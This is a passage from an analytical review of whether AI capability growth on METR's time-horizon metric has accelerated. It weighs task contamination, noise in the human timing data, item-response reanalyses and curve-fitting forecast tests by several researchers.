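The larger task set of January 2026 did not remove the problem. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that leaving out the 34 publicly available tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but reduces Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, the small set of eight-hour research problems. On four of the five RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%.

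Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Claude Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them. METR suspects that the model is just very good at problems where the goal is to optimise a result. Even so, a few tasks account for about three quarters of a doubling in the newest model's horizon, and this affects the change of slope far more than the slope since 2019.

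### Human times that nobody measured

According to Nguyen and Fithian, the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) is an expert's estimate rather than a measurement from timed attempts. These estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, where METR has human timings for only five of 31. For the tasks it did time, including those five, METR typically collected only about four human attempts each.

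METR compared repeated attempts at the same tasks to measure how noisy the times are. About 80% of single attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.6.

Random errors in task times tend to overstate the length of tasks near the top of METR's range. Some of the tasks it lists at 20 hours really take ten, and others really take 40. The set contains far more ten-hour tasks than 40-hour ones, so overestimates are more common. A model that solves these tasks gets credit for longer work than it did.

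METR tried two ways of measuring this effect. Capping all human times at eight hours cuts the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. In the other method, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), METR adds extra random noise to the human times, measures how much the horizons rise, and extrapolates back to zero noise. This reduces the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes. SIMEX is rough, and METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60% for the best models.

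METR estimates that the noise made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so it biases the estimated change in slope toward acceleration. If the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 were 30% shorter, the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would rise from 113 to 144 days, while the one since GPT-4 would rise only from 151 to 164 days.

METR's January note gives reasons for less concern about the long-run trend. Random noise in the human times made little difference in the original sensitivity analysis. The longest tasks are also about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. But the note includes a caveat from Tom Cunningham, a colleague of its author. If METR systematically overestimates or underestimates the length of its longest tasks, it could misjudge how much progress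 accelerated in 2025. For example, if such an error has doubled the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, correcting it would lengthen the average doubling time since GPT-2 by 8%, but the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet by about 70%.

An error of this type distorted one of METR's comparisons. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for which annotators estimated how long a human would take. They found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. The researchers then had people attempt four problems from the easiest category, which they had rated at 3.9 minutes based on the annotators' time range. These attempts took 33 minutes on average. The two attempts they timed in the one-to-four-hour category were close to the estimate. Underestimating the times for only the easy problems shortens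 the measured horizons of weak models and makes the trend too steep.

Some errors in METR's own task set probably bias the estimate in the other direction. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look harder than they are, which lengthens the horizons of early models and so makes the slope too shallow.

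The longest measured times may be too short for a different reason. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that testers could drop a task if they were making no progress, and that METR mostly cut them off after eight hours. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up early. Although METR paid for up to eight hours per task, they calculated a 50% time horizon of only about an hour and a half for the testers themselves, which they consider artificially low. Because METR averages only successful attempts, it leaves out many of the slow ones, especially on long tasks. This would make the slope too shallow, though including failed attempts in the LessWrong check changed the doubling time by less than 10%. Expert estimates have no eight-hour cut-off, so the unmeasured long tasks need not share this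 bias.

### Who the human testers were

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph* (2026), argues that the human completion times are too unreliable to support any conclusion about the pace of progress. The 140 HCAST testers came mainly from the professional networks of METR's employees, and Witkin calculates that they made about three successful attempts per task. He considers the testers far too few, and drawn from too narrow a group, to represent software engineers in general.

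He also objects that paying testers $50 to $100 an hour meant slower testers earned more. But the scheme also included bonuses for speed. A successful tester received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task, and the fastest received a further bonus at the full rate. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester on $75 an hour could earn an extra $75 by working an hour longer, but might lose a $300 bonus for being the fastest. A tester with no chance of being the fastest would still have had a reason to go slowly.

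METR agrees that its human times are probably too long for experts who know the project, because its testers lacked context. In its January note, METR adds that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than its testers, and estimates that using ordinary averages instead of geometric means would lengthen the times by about 25%. These choices mostly affect the level of the trend. Slow testers would change the slope only if the ratio of their times to experts' times changed with task length. This is possible, since knowing a project may save a larger share of the time on long tasks, but neither Witkin nor METR has measured it.

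Witkin's objection about training data bears more directly on the slope. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original study. Eleven of these consist of tasks with public solutions, and another ten consist of tasks that are themselves public. If models have memorised some of the answers, their measured horizons are too long. Newer models may have seen more of the answers, which would make the slope too steep. METR compared public and private tasks and found that most horizons barely changed, which is some reassurance. But METR counted only 28 of its 157 current HCAST tasks as public, a much smaller share than Witkin's, so its private set may still include tasks that he would regard as compromised.

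A reader of Witkin's article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, objected in the comments that the chart clearly contains some information and should change people's views at least a little. Witkin replied that it shouldn't change them at all. He accepts that AI systems have become better at software engineering, but thinks there is too much noise to say how much or how fast. He doesn't accept similar trends on other benchmarks as confirmation, because many of those benchmarks also use unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long humans take to do them.

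His criticisms threaten the evidence for the recent speed-up much more than the evidence for the long-run trend. The horizon grew 91-fold between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with an average doubling time of 151 days. That average would rise to METR's original 212 days if METR had overestimated the length of long tasks by a factor 3.6 times as large as for short ones. The growth would disappear entirely only if that ratio were 91, and neither hourly pay nor a narrow group of testers could plausibly produce so large an error. A ratio of only 1.8 would remove the faster pace after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An error of that size shared across the long tasks is quite possible, because 26 of the 31 longest have no human timings.

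## Does every doubling stand for the same gain in ability?

Measuring human times perfectly would not make equal steps on METR's scale equally hard. On METR's logarithmic chart, the step from 3 minutes to 30 is as tall as the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If the first step is much easier for an AI system than the second, a system that improves at a constant pace will get through it faster, and its progress will then seem to slow. A change in doubling time reflects a change in how fast ability is improving only if every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty.

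Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption in October 2026, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that it roughly holds for most task lengths, but not for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI.

### Replacing the straight line with a curve

METR's usual method fits a separate steepness for each AI system. In its March 2026 note, METR also tried a version in which all systems share one:

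log-odds of success = α − β × log₂ t

The log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. They are zero at 50% and rise with p. The system's ability is α, the time a human takes to do the task is t, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time t doubles. This version predicted results on unseen tasks better than the usual one. Nguyen and Fithian also found it better on 11 of their 12 measures, so they used it as the baseline for their own models.

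In the baseline, every doubling of human time adds the same difficulty, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. Their first model drops this restriction:

log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here f is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces. It can get steeper or flatter but never falls. All 26 systems share the same curve, so it describes how difficulty for AI in general rises with human time. In March, METR had tried fitting a separate spline to each system, but these did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because the splines were fitted separately. METR had said in January that it had too few tasks to fit more than a couple of extra parameters. A shared curve avoids this problem because every system's results help to estimate the same few parameters.

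The second model is a form of item response theory. It gives each task its own difficulty, θ, which takes the place of f(log₂ t) in the formula above:

θ = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Two ten-minute tasks can now differ in difficulty, either because one belongs to a family of tasks that are hard for AI systems or because of something specific to that task. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty.

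The item-response model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at the same task to end the same way. A baseline that treats the attempts as independent predicts that about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks, so the model gives them less weight.

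### Testing the curves on unseen tasks

A flexible curve can always fit existing data at least as well as a straight line, so the two should be compared on tasks that were not used to fit them. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out once. They kept each family within one group because tasks in the same family can be near-copies of each other.

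Nguyen and Fithian then graded the predictions with four scores. The log score penalises confident mistakes heavily. The Brier score, where lower is better, is the squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a 70% prediction scores 0.09 if the attempt succeeds and 0.49 if it fails. The other two scores assess the 50% and 80% horizons directly by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They calculated each score with three weightings, which gave 12 measures in total. One weighting counts all tasks equally, another counts all families equally, and the third is METR's compromise between the two.

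Both models' point estimates beat the baseline on all 12 measures. This is weaker evidence than 12 independent results would be, because all the measures use the same predictions on the same tasks. For most individual AI systems, the improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the case for the new models depends on the pooled results.

Much of the gain comes from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, the baseline and the two new models give almost the same success curves. The new models therefore change the results for 2023 and 2024 far more than those for 2026.

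### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The raw success rates of six systems with horizons in or near that flat range, including GPT-4o, also barely change across it, whereas the baseline has to keep sloping there. For some of the six, the new 50% horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval.

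A hypothetical example shows why horizons are so unstable there. Suppose that a system succeeds at 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, with the rate falling gradually in between. Its 50% horizon is about eight minutes. If its success rate rises by two percentage points on every task, the horizon moves to 30 minutes. If the rate falls by two points, the horizon drops to two minutes. A four-point difference in success rate therefore changes the horizon by a factor of 15.

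Earlier work on METR's data had found no such problem. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item-response model to several benchmarks and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with human completion times for METR's 170 original tasks. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to multiplying the human time by about 2.26. From this relationship, the paper estimated a doubling time of about six months.

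The two findings are compatible. METR's tasks span almost 17 doublings of human time and the flat stretch covers only about four, so a straight line can fit the whole range well and still be wrong within that stretch. Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a straight line, but they assume that ability and time horizons have both grown at a steady exponential rate, so their argument can't be used to check whether the pace has changed. Their measured fit does not depend on this argument. Ho and colleagues' proposed conversion of ECI points into doublings relies on a similar straight line.

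Nguyen and Fithian don't establish why the curve is flat. They write that where difficulty varies a lot but doesn't rise with human time, it may be hard to predict, or human time may be the wrong predictor. The mix of tasks could also be responsible. METR warns that its tasks differ in topic and messiness, so the kinds that happen to be common at a given length strongly influence the results. If the suite's two-minute tasks are unusually hard for AI, or its 20-minute tasks unusually easy, the curve will flatten between them. A new set of tasks might then produce a flat stretch somewhere else, or none.

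Work on a different benchmark also gives reason for caution about the spacing. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), a study of a well-known set of mathematical programming problems, treats time horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on its tasks and its human baseline. It compared METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two curves ranked the AI models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. This agreement supports the ranking of the models much more strongly than the size of the gaps between them, since two horizons of the same order of magnitude can still be three doublings apart.

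### METR's points as a measure of ability

A second result in Nguyen and Fithian's paper largely supports METR's chart, despite the flat stretch. Their item-response model estimates each system's ability, α, directly from its results on all the tasks. These estimates, called Rasch abilities after the simplest type of item-response model, have no units, so Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted them to match METR's published horizons as closely as possible on a logarithmic scale. After this adjustment, the two sets of points almost coincide (R² = 0.996). The abilities are visibly closer to METR's horizons than the item-response model's own time horizons are.

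This is because METR's method uses a system's performance on every task, from those that take seconds to those that take many hours. The flat stretch is short enough that assuming a straight line still gives roughly the right ability, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes. METR's chart may therefore measure ability well, even though the label on its vertical axis is misleading. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this was partly luck, because if the curve had bent more, the ability estimates would have been wrong too. They do not dispute the exponential rise.

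Equal steps on the ability scale multiply a system's odds of success by the same factor on every task. A gain of one unit of log-odds, for example, raises the success rate from 50% to 73% on one task and from 73% to 88% on an easier one. Equal steps are not equally useful, however. METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can take over. Even if an AI needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take more labour to fix.

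### The change of slope in 2024

Frontier models crossed the flat stretch at about the time progress seems to have sped up. METR's original estimates were 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 and 9.2 minutes for GPT-4o. *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces those estimates, also lists 22 minutes for o1-preview (September 2024), the first of OpenAI's reasoning models. By December, the full o1 was past the stretch, at 39 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not analyse the 2024 change in slope, so any link between that change and the flat stretch is an inference.

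Steady progress in ability could look like a burst if some doublings of the horizon require less of a gain than others. Suppose that ability rises by one unit every 150 days, and that doubling the horizon takes one unit of ability, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it takes a quarter of a unit. The horizon would then double every 150 days up to 2 minutes, about every 38 days until it reached 30 minutes, and every 150 days after that. It would grow from 2 to 30 minutes in about five months instead of 19. On a chart, this one-time jump would be easy to mistake for a lasting increase in pace.

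That is not a serious objection to METR's chart, because METR did not plot the horizons from the item-response model. Its published points lie very close to the rescaled abilities, which the flat stretch does not distort. An R² of 0.996 leaves 0.4% of the variation unexplained. Because the frontier horizons on the chart range from two seconds to at least 16 hours, that is a typical gap of roughly a quarter of a doubling. On the TH1.1 tasks, the horizon grew by 4.6 doublings in the 11 months between GPT-4o and o3. Even gaps several times larger than the typical one would explain only a small part of that growth.

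The timing also counts against this explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both have horizons inside the flat stretch, where steady progress should have produced rapid growth. But the horizon rose by only 0.8 doublings in the 14 months between them, or about 550 days per doubling. From GPT-4o to o1 it doubled about every 99 days, and most of that growth was also inside the stretch. A distorted scale would have magnified the gains in both periods, so it cannot explain why growth was so much faster in the second, though noise in a few estimates could.

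If anything, the flat stretch would make the speed-up after February 2025 look smaller than it was. On the newer tasks, about three of the four doublings between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were inside the stretch, while all the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 was above it. If the minutes are taken literally, the earlier doublings were therefore smaller gains in ability than the later ones. If METR's points already represent ability, as the close match suggests, neither period needs much correction.

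### Tasks longer than those in the set

The curve is roughly straight from 30 minutes to 30 hours, the length of METR's longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume in advance that longer tasks will continue the pattern. The curve could flatten again or become unusually steep, and a method that assumes a straight line would not detect either change.

A working month of 167 hours is about 14 times Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, close to the ratio of 15 between 30 minutes and 2 minutes. If tasks hardly got harder for AI between 12 hours and a month, a small improvement in ability could take the horizon to a month. If difficulty rose unusually steeply over that range, the horizon could seem to stall while ability kept growing at its old pace.

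Long tasks also tend to involve different kinds of work from short ones. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. A three-year horizon could mean that the AI can replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. None of METR's tasks involve back-and-forth with a human, so its data cannot be used to tell which meaning applies. Anyone who adds longer tasks to the set has to decide what counts as a typical month-long task, and different reasonable choices could give quite different trends.

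There is also a reason to expect the curve of difficulty against human time to flatten eventually. Kwa and colleagues argued that an AI able to match human experts on every task would have an infinite time horizon. In Nguyen and Fithian's model, a system with finite ability can have an infinite horizon only if difficulty eventually stops rising with human time. So if such an AI is possible, steady gains in ability would take the horizon to infinity in a finite time, and METR's chart would show superexponential growth even though ability had not accelerated.

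## Can the data tell steady exponential growth from acceleration?

Researchers test whether the trend in log horizons is straight or bends upward by fitting several curves to the same AI models' horizons and comparing the errors. The most flexible curve tends to have the smallest error on the models used for fitting, so it is fairer to fit each curve only to the earlier models and check how well it predicts the horizons of the later ones.

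Tests of this kind favour a change in the growth rate around 2024 over a constant doubling time. They can't yet show whether the doubling time has kept shrinking since then.

### Why a close fit is not enough

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025. The curve rises fastest on 6 June 2025 and then slows towards a ceiling. Its mean squared error is 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

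Having one more parameter than the exponential helps the S-curve fit, and so does measuring errors in minutes. A 10% miss on a 160-minute horizon then counts 256 times as much as one on a 10-minute horizon, but the two count equally on METR's logarithmic scale. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable.

The fitted curve soon failed as a forecast. An S-curve of this type is steepest at half its ceiling. METR estimated a horizon of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so a curve that is steepest in June, between those two values, must level off at about 190 to 280 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the data set, has a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours on the newer tasks.

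Ge and colleagues did not intend their curve as a rigorous forecast, and their second argument doesn't depend on it. They treat capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves can keep growing roughly exponentially, at a declining rate, until the last one flattens. A straight line on METR's chart could therefore come from a series of technologies, each adding growth as the previous one levelled off. They accept that the data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth.

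### Epoch AI's test

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is the most thorough attempt to compare curves by their predictions. It covers four measures:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5;
- the natural logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1;
- a mathematics index, which combines answers to individual questions from several maths benchmarks by item response theory;
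- a similar index for WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted parameters. The last column shows what each curve would mean for METR's doubling time.

| Type of growth | Curve | Formula | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
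| Steady | Global linear | y = a + bt | Constant |
| One change | Reasoning split | Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others | One constant value for each group |
| One change | Piecewise linear | One straight line, or two with a break between them | Changes once at most |
| Continuing acceleration | Log-augmented linear | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Shrinks slowly |
| Continuing acceleration | Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Shrinks as the pace rises by the same amount each year |
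| Continuing acceleration | Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Shrinks at a rate that depends on p |
| Continuing acceleration | Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Shrinks by the same percentage each year |
| Acceleration to infinity | Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Reaches zero at the date t₀ |

The piecewise curve includes a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a statistical penalty for extra parameters. The reasoning split allows both a jump in level and a change of slope. Epoch AI constrained the last five curves so that they cannot bend downward, and no candidate levels off. The test can therefore compare steady growth with acceleration, but it was not designed to detect an approaching plateau.

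Epoch AI tested each curve on an expanding window of data. It fitted the curve to the models released by a cutoff date, predicted the later ones, then added one more model to the window and repeated the process. For METR's horizon, the first window ended in January 2024. At each step, Epoch AI calculated the root mean square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large misses, for the next model alone and for all models within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. It had chosen six months as the main measure in advance, as a compromise between looking far enough ahead to make a real forecast and having only a short history to test on.

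Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because the choice of models can make progress appear to accelerate. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the records into daily values, either by carrying the best score forward or by drawing a straight line from each record to the next. The straight lines prevent a busier release schedule from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four versions.

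Finally, Epoch AI checked whether the winning curve ranked first only because of a few observations. It dropped each model in turn, or each continuous tenth of the daily data, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials joined a group of "best-performing" curves. In a series of fewer than 20 models, one trial is more than 5% of the total, so a curve can join the group if it beats the winner when just one particular model is dropped. Epoch AI describes the procedure as approximate, not as a formal statistical test.

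### Three measures sped up and one did not

Epoch AI reports strong evidence that progress on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index was faster than a single straight line from 2023 onward would allow. Across the three, fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best. The line for reasoning models started higher and was roughly two to three times as steep as the line for non-reasoning models. On METR's chart, that would cut the doubling time to between a half and a third of its earlier value.

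But several of the other accelerating curves also predicted well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The result is much stronger evidence against a constant doubling time since 2023 than for any particular alternative. The doubling time may have fallen once, or it may still be falling.

The three measures are also less independent than they appear. They largely cover the same AI models, and the ECI includes several of the benchmarks in the mathematics index, among them FrontierMath and MATH Level 5. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, which AI developers have deliberately targeted. A program can check answers in these fields, so they are well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

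WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools, which are unusual conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML is a programming test with automatic scoring, so easy checking cannot fully explain the speed-up elsewhere. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of slope hard to detect, so it is weak evidence against acceleration.

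### Moss's reanalysis of METR's data

In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss estimated the difficulty of the tasks, the ability of the models and the trend in ability together, whereas METR estimates the horizons first and then the trend. His method is Bayesian, so he started with a range of plausible values for each quantity (the prior) and used the data to narrow it to get the posterior.

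Using a straight trend, he estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. If the model and its priors are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. His estimate is about 131 days, the same as METR's own figure for models since 2023.

Moss then replaced the straight line with three other shapes. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve flattens towards a ceiling. All three fitted the data about as well as the straight line. The fitted power law accelerated, and Moss concluded that, at least in that version, the data do not support growth slower than exponential. But because the saturating curve also fitted well, the data do little to narrow down what happens next.

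The table gives his average dates for reaching two 50% horizons, with 95% credible intervals in brackets. He took the second threshold, 125 years of human work, from the forecasting group AI Futures.

| Trend | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
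| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic differ by ten months for the shorter horizon and by more than two and a half years for the longer one. Moss says all of his intervals are too narrow because he treated the human times as exact.

He also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date was almost identical to the prior, so the data provided very little information about it. A singularity date forecast by fitting such a curve to these data would mostly reflect the forecaster's initial assumptions.

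His near-tie is consistent with Epoch AI's result. One of his scores, the Brier score, measures how well a model predicts success on individual tasks. His model lets each AI system lie above or below the trend, so a system's estimated ability depends mostly on its many task results, whatever the trend's shape. All four trends should therefore score about the same on individual tasks, even if one is much better at predicting the next AI system. Epoch AI tested those predictions directly.

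The two analyses also cover different periods. Moss's main results use only TH1.1 data. Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the accelerating and saturating shapes would probably fit the earlier years poorly, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the full period best. Moss then added the older data. The four shapes still scored about equally, but he noticed a bend before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) that none of the smooth curves fit well. He had not tried fitting a broken line because of the computing time.

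Korenblit, a data-science student who replied to the post, fitted a broken line, with an added allowance for errors in the human times. The break fell in early 2024, and the slope was almost eight times as steep after it as before (3.14 compared with 0.41). In a comparison that weights each curve by how much it helps to predict held-out data, the broken line received 64% of the weight. But the straight line fitted almost as well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

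### A dispute about the 80% horizon

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten. He argued that they apply to tasks of average difficulty, while users care about how a model does on a task picked at random. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on an average one-hour task will do worse on a random one.

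Kwa objected that METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, easy and hard, so its estimate is already closer to Moss's figure for a random task than to his figure for an average one. For a model Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's estimate was 42 minutes, and Moss's were about 110 minutes for an average task and 5 for a random one. Moss withdrew his description of METR's method. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built his own Bayesian model for random tasks, and its 80% horizons for recent leading AI models were about twice METR's. Barry suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as variation in task difficulty.

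These disagreements affect the level of the trend much more than its shape. With a straight-line trend, switching from average to random tasks moves the projected date of a one-month 80% horizon back 20 months, from February 2029 to October 2030. With a quadratic trend, the delay is 11 months.

### Why the shapes look alike over two years

A straight line can closely fit an accelerating trend. Suppose the doubling time shrinks smoothly from 200 days to 100 over two years. The best straight line through that period has a doubling time of 133 days and is never more than 0.30 doublings from the true curve. Two joined lines, with a break after one year, stay within 0.08 doublings, or about 5% of the horizon. By comparison, METR's error for a single model has typically been about one doubling in either direction.

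The exponential and accelerating curves diverge only after the period used for fitting. The table shows how far the true curve gets ahead of each fit if the acceleration continues.

| Fit to the first two years | Largest gap in those years (doublings) | Gap six months later | Gap a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 0.30 | 0.88 | 1.67 |
| Two joined lines | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.99 |

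A gap of 0.42 doublings means that the true horizon is about a third longer than the two joined lines predict. Error in a single model's horizon could easily hide a difference of that size. A test at six months, the distance at which Epoch AI chose to compare its curves, has a fair chance of rejecting the single straight line but much less chance of distinguishing a one-off change of pace from a continuing one.

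A one-time jump in capability can look like either steady exponential growth or acceleration. Suppose the doubling time stays at 200 days for two years, but a new technique introduced halfway through doubles the time horizon of every later model. A single straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons then gives a doubling time of 142 days, and the typical model lies only a quarter of a doubling from it. Distinguishing the jump from a faster trend requires enough models before and after it to measure the slope on each side.

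All these comparisons also assume that equal steps on the scale are equal gains in capability. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale shows that this assumption can fail. The problem is more serious for the ECI and the other indices, because their units come entirely from the statistical model. Stretching the top of such a scale would make steady progress look like acceleration without changing the ranking of any AI model.

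### How much a few models can show

For METR's horizon, the expanding window gives only about ten rounds of forecasts. Neighbouring rounds test forecasts on many of the same models, so one unusually strong model can count against the straight line several times. The reasoning split gives the same forecasts as the straight line until the window contains a reasoning model, the first of which appeared in September 2024. All the evidence that the split predicts better therefore comes from the later rounds.

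The reasoning split had a further advantage because the analysts chose the candidate curves in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had done well. The test hides later scores from each curve during fitting, but someone making forecasts in early 2024 would not have included a separate curve for reasoning models. The record contains at most one clear change of pace, so it provides little evidence about how often such changes happen or how long they last.

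Ho and colleagues measured this kind of uncertainty with artificial data. They generated benchmark scores for simulated AI models whose capability growth suddenly doubled, then applied their two-line fit. They counted the change as detected if the later slope was at least twice the earlier one. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two to three months when all models had sped up. Noise affected detection time the most, and raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the acceleration made little difference.

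That speed came with many false alarms. When the simulated models had not accelerated, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If an analyst thinks an acceleration is as likely as not, a detection should raise that probability from 50% to only about 72%, even if the method never misses a real one. Ho and colleagues recommend using it as a warning that calls for further investigation. The false-alarm rate does not apply to Epoch AI's later test, which compares predictions, but that test also relies on a short and noisy series.

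On the real data, their method put the break in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just short of their threshold of two.

### Did reasoning models cause the change?

Ho and colleagues put the break five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, as did Epoch AI in an earlier analysis of the ECI. Korenblit puts the break in METR's data in early 2024. If these dates are right, the faster trend began before anyone could use a reasoning model. However, Epoch AI's analysis put the break in METR's horizon in October 2024, after the release.

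But fitting two lines that must meet at the break tends to date the break too early if capability also jumped. Epoch AI again fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, using ECI data up to September 2026. The reasoning line rises by 14 points a year and the other by 6. When the first reasoning model was released, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other, or about nine months of progress at the older pace. Extended backwards, the two lines meet in early February 2024. Fitting two joined lines to this pattern could therefore put the break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September 2024.

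The same data give a better reason to doubt that reasoning models explain all of the acceleration. Among the models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the record score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 points over the following year, up to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a nearly flat year with one close to the pace of the reasoning models. The flat year may be partly due to measurement error, since GPT-4's score has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. But even if its true score was 121, non-reasoning models improved about twice as fast in the second year as in the first.

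The evidence for a jump in level is stronger because it does not depend on a trend line. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best non-reasoning model at the time scored 135.2. In late February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI counts as a reasoning model, scored 4 points more than GPT-4.5, which was released three days later.

The two groups overlap too briefly to show whether the difference in slope comes from the type of model or the date. Epoch AI counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the two lines share less than six months, and every model from March 2025 onward is in the reasoning group. Anything else that sped up progress around that time would produce the same split. In its April report, Epoch AI names two other changes from the same few months: more computing power spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning after the initial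 training. Developers could have begun to benefit from the heavier reinforcement learning before they released any reasoning model. That would fit the faster pace of non-reasoning models in 2024, but none of these analyses tests this.

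## Do other benchmarks show the same speed-up?

A single doubling time shows how fast a field is progressing, but not whether progress has sped up. If the time horizon on a benchmark has doubled every three months since the first data point, progress is fast but has not accelerated. Progress on another benchmark would have accelerated if its doubling time fell from 20 months to ten, even though it would still be slower than METR's long-run trend. Showing a speed-up requires comparable results from before and after the change, and most benchmarks saturate too soon to provide them.

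Outside METR's own data, the best evidence of a speed-up comes from the ECI, whose record score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. Two sets of cybersecurity tests also suggest a speed-up. For office work and computer use, researchers have measured how good AI systems are, and sometimes how fast they improve, but not whether the pace has changed.

### The ECI's break in April 2024

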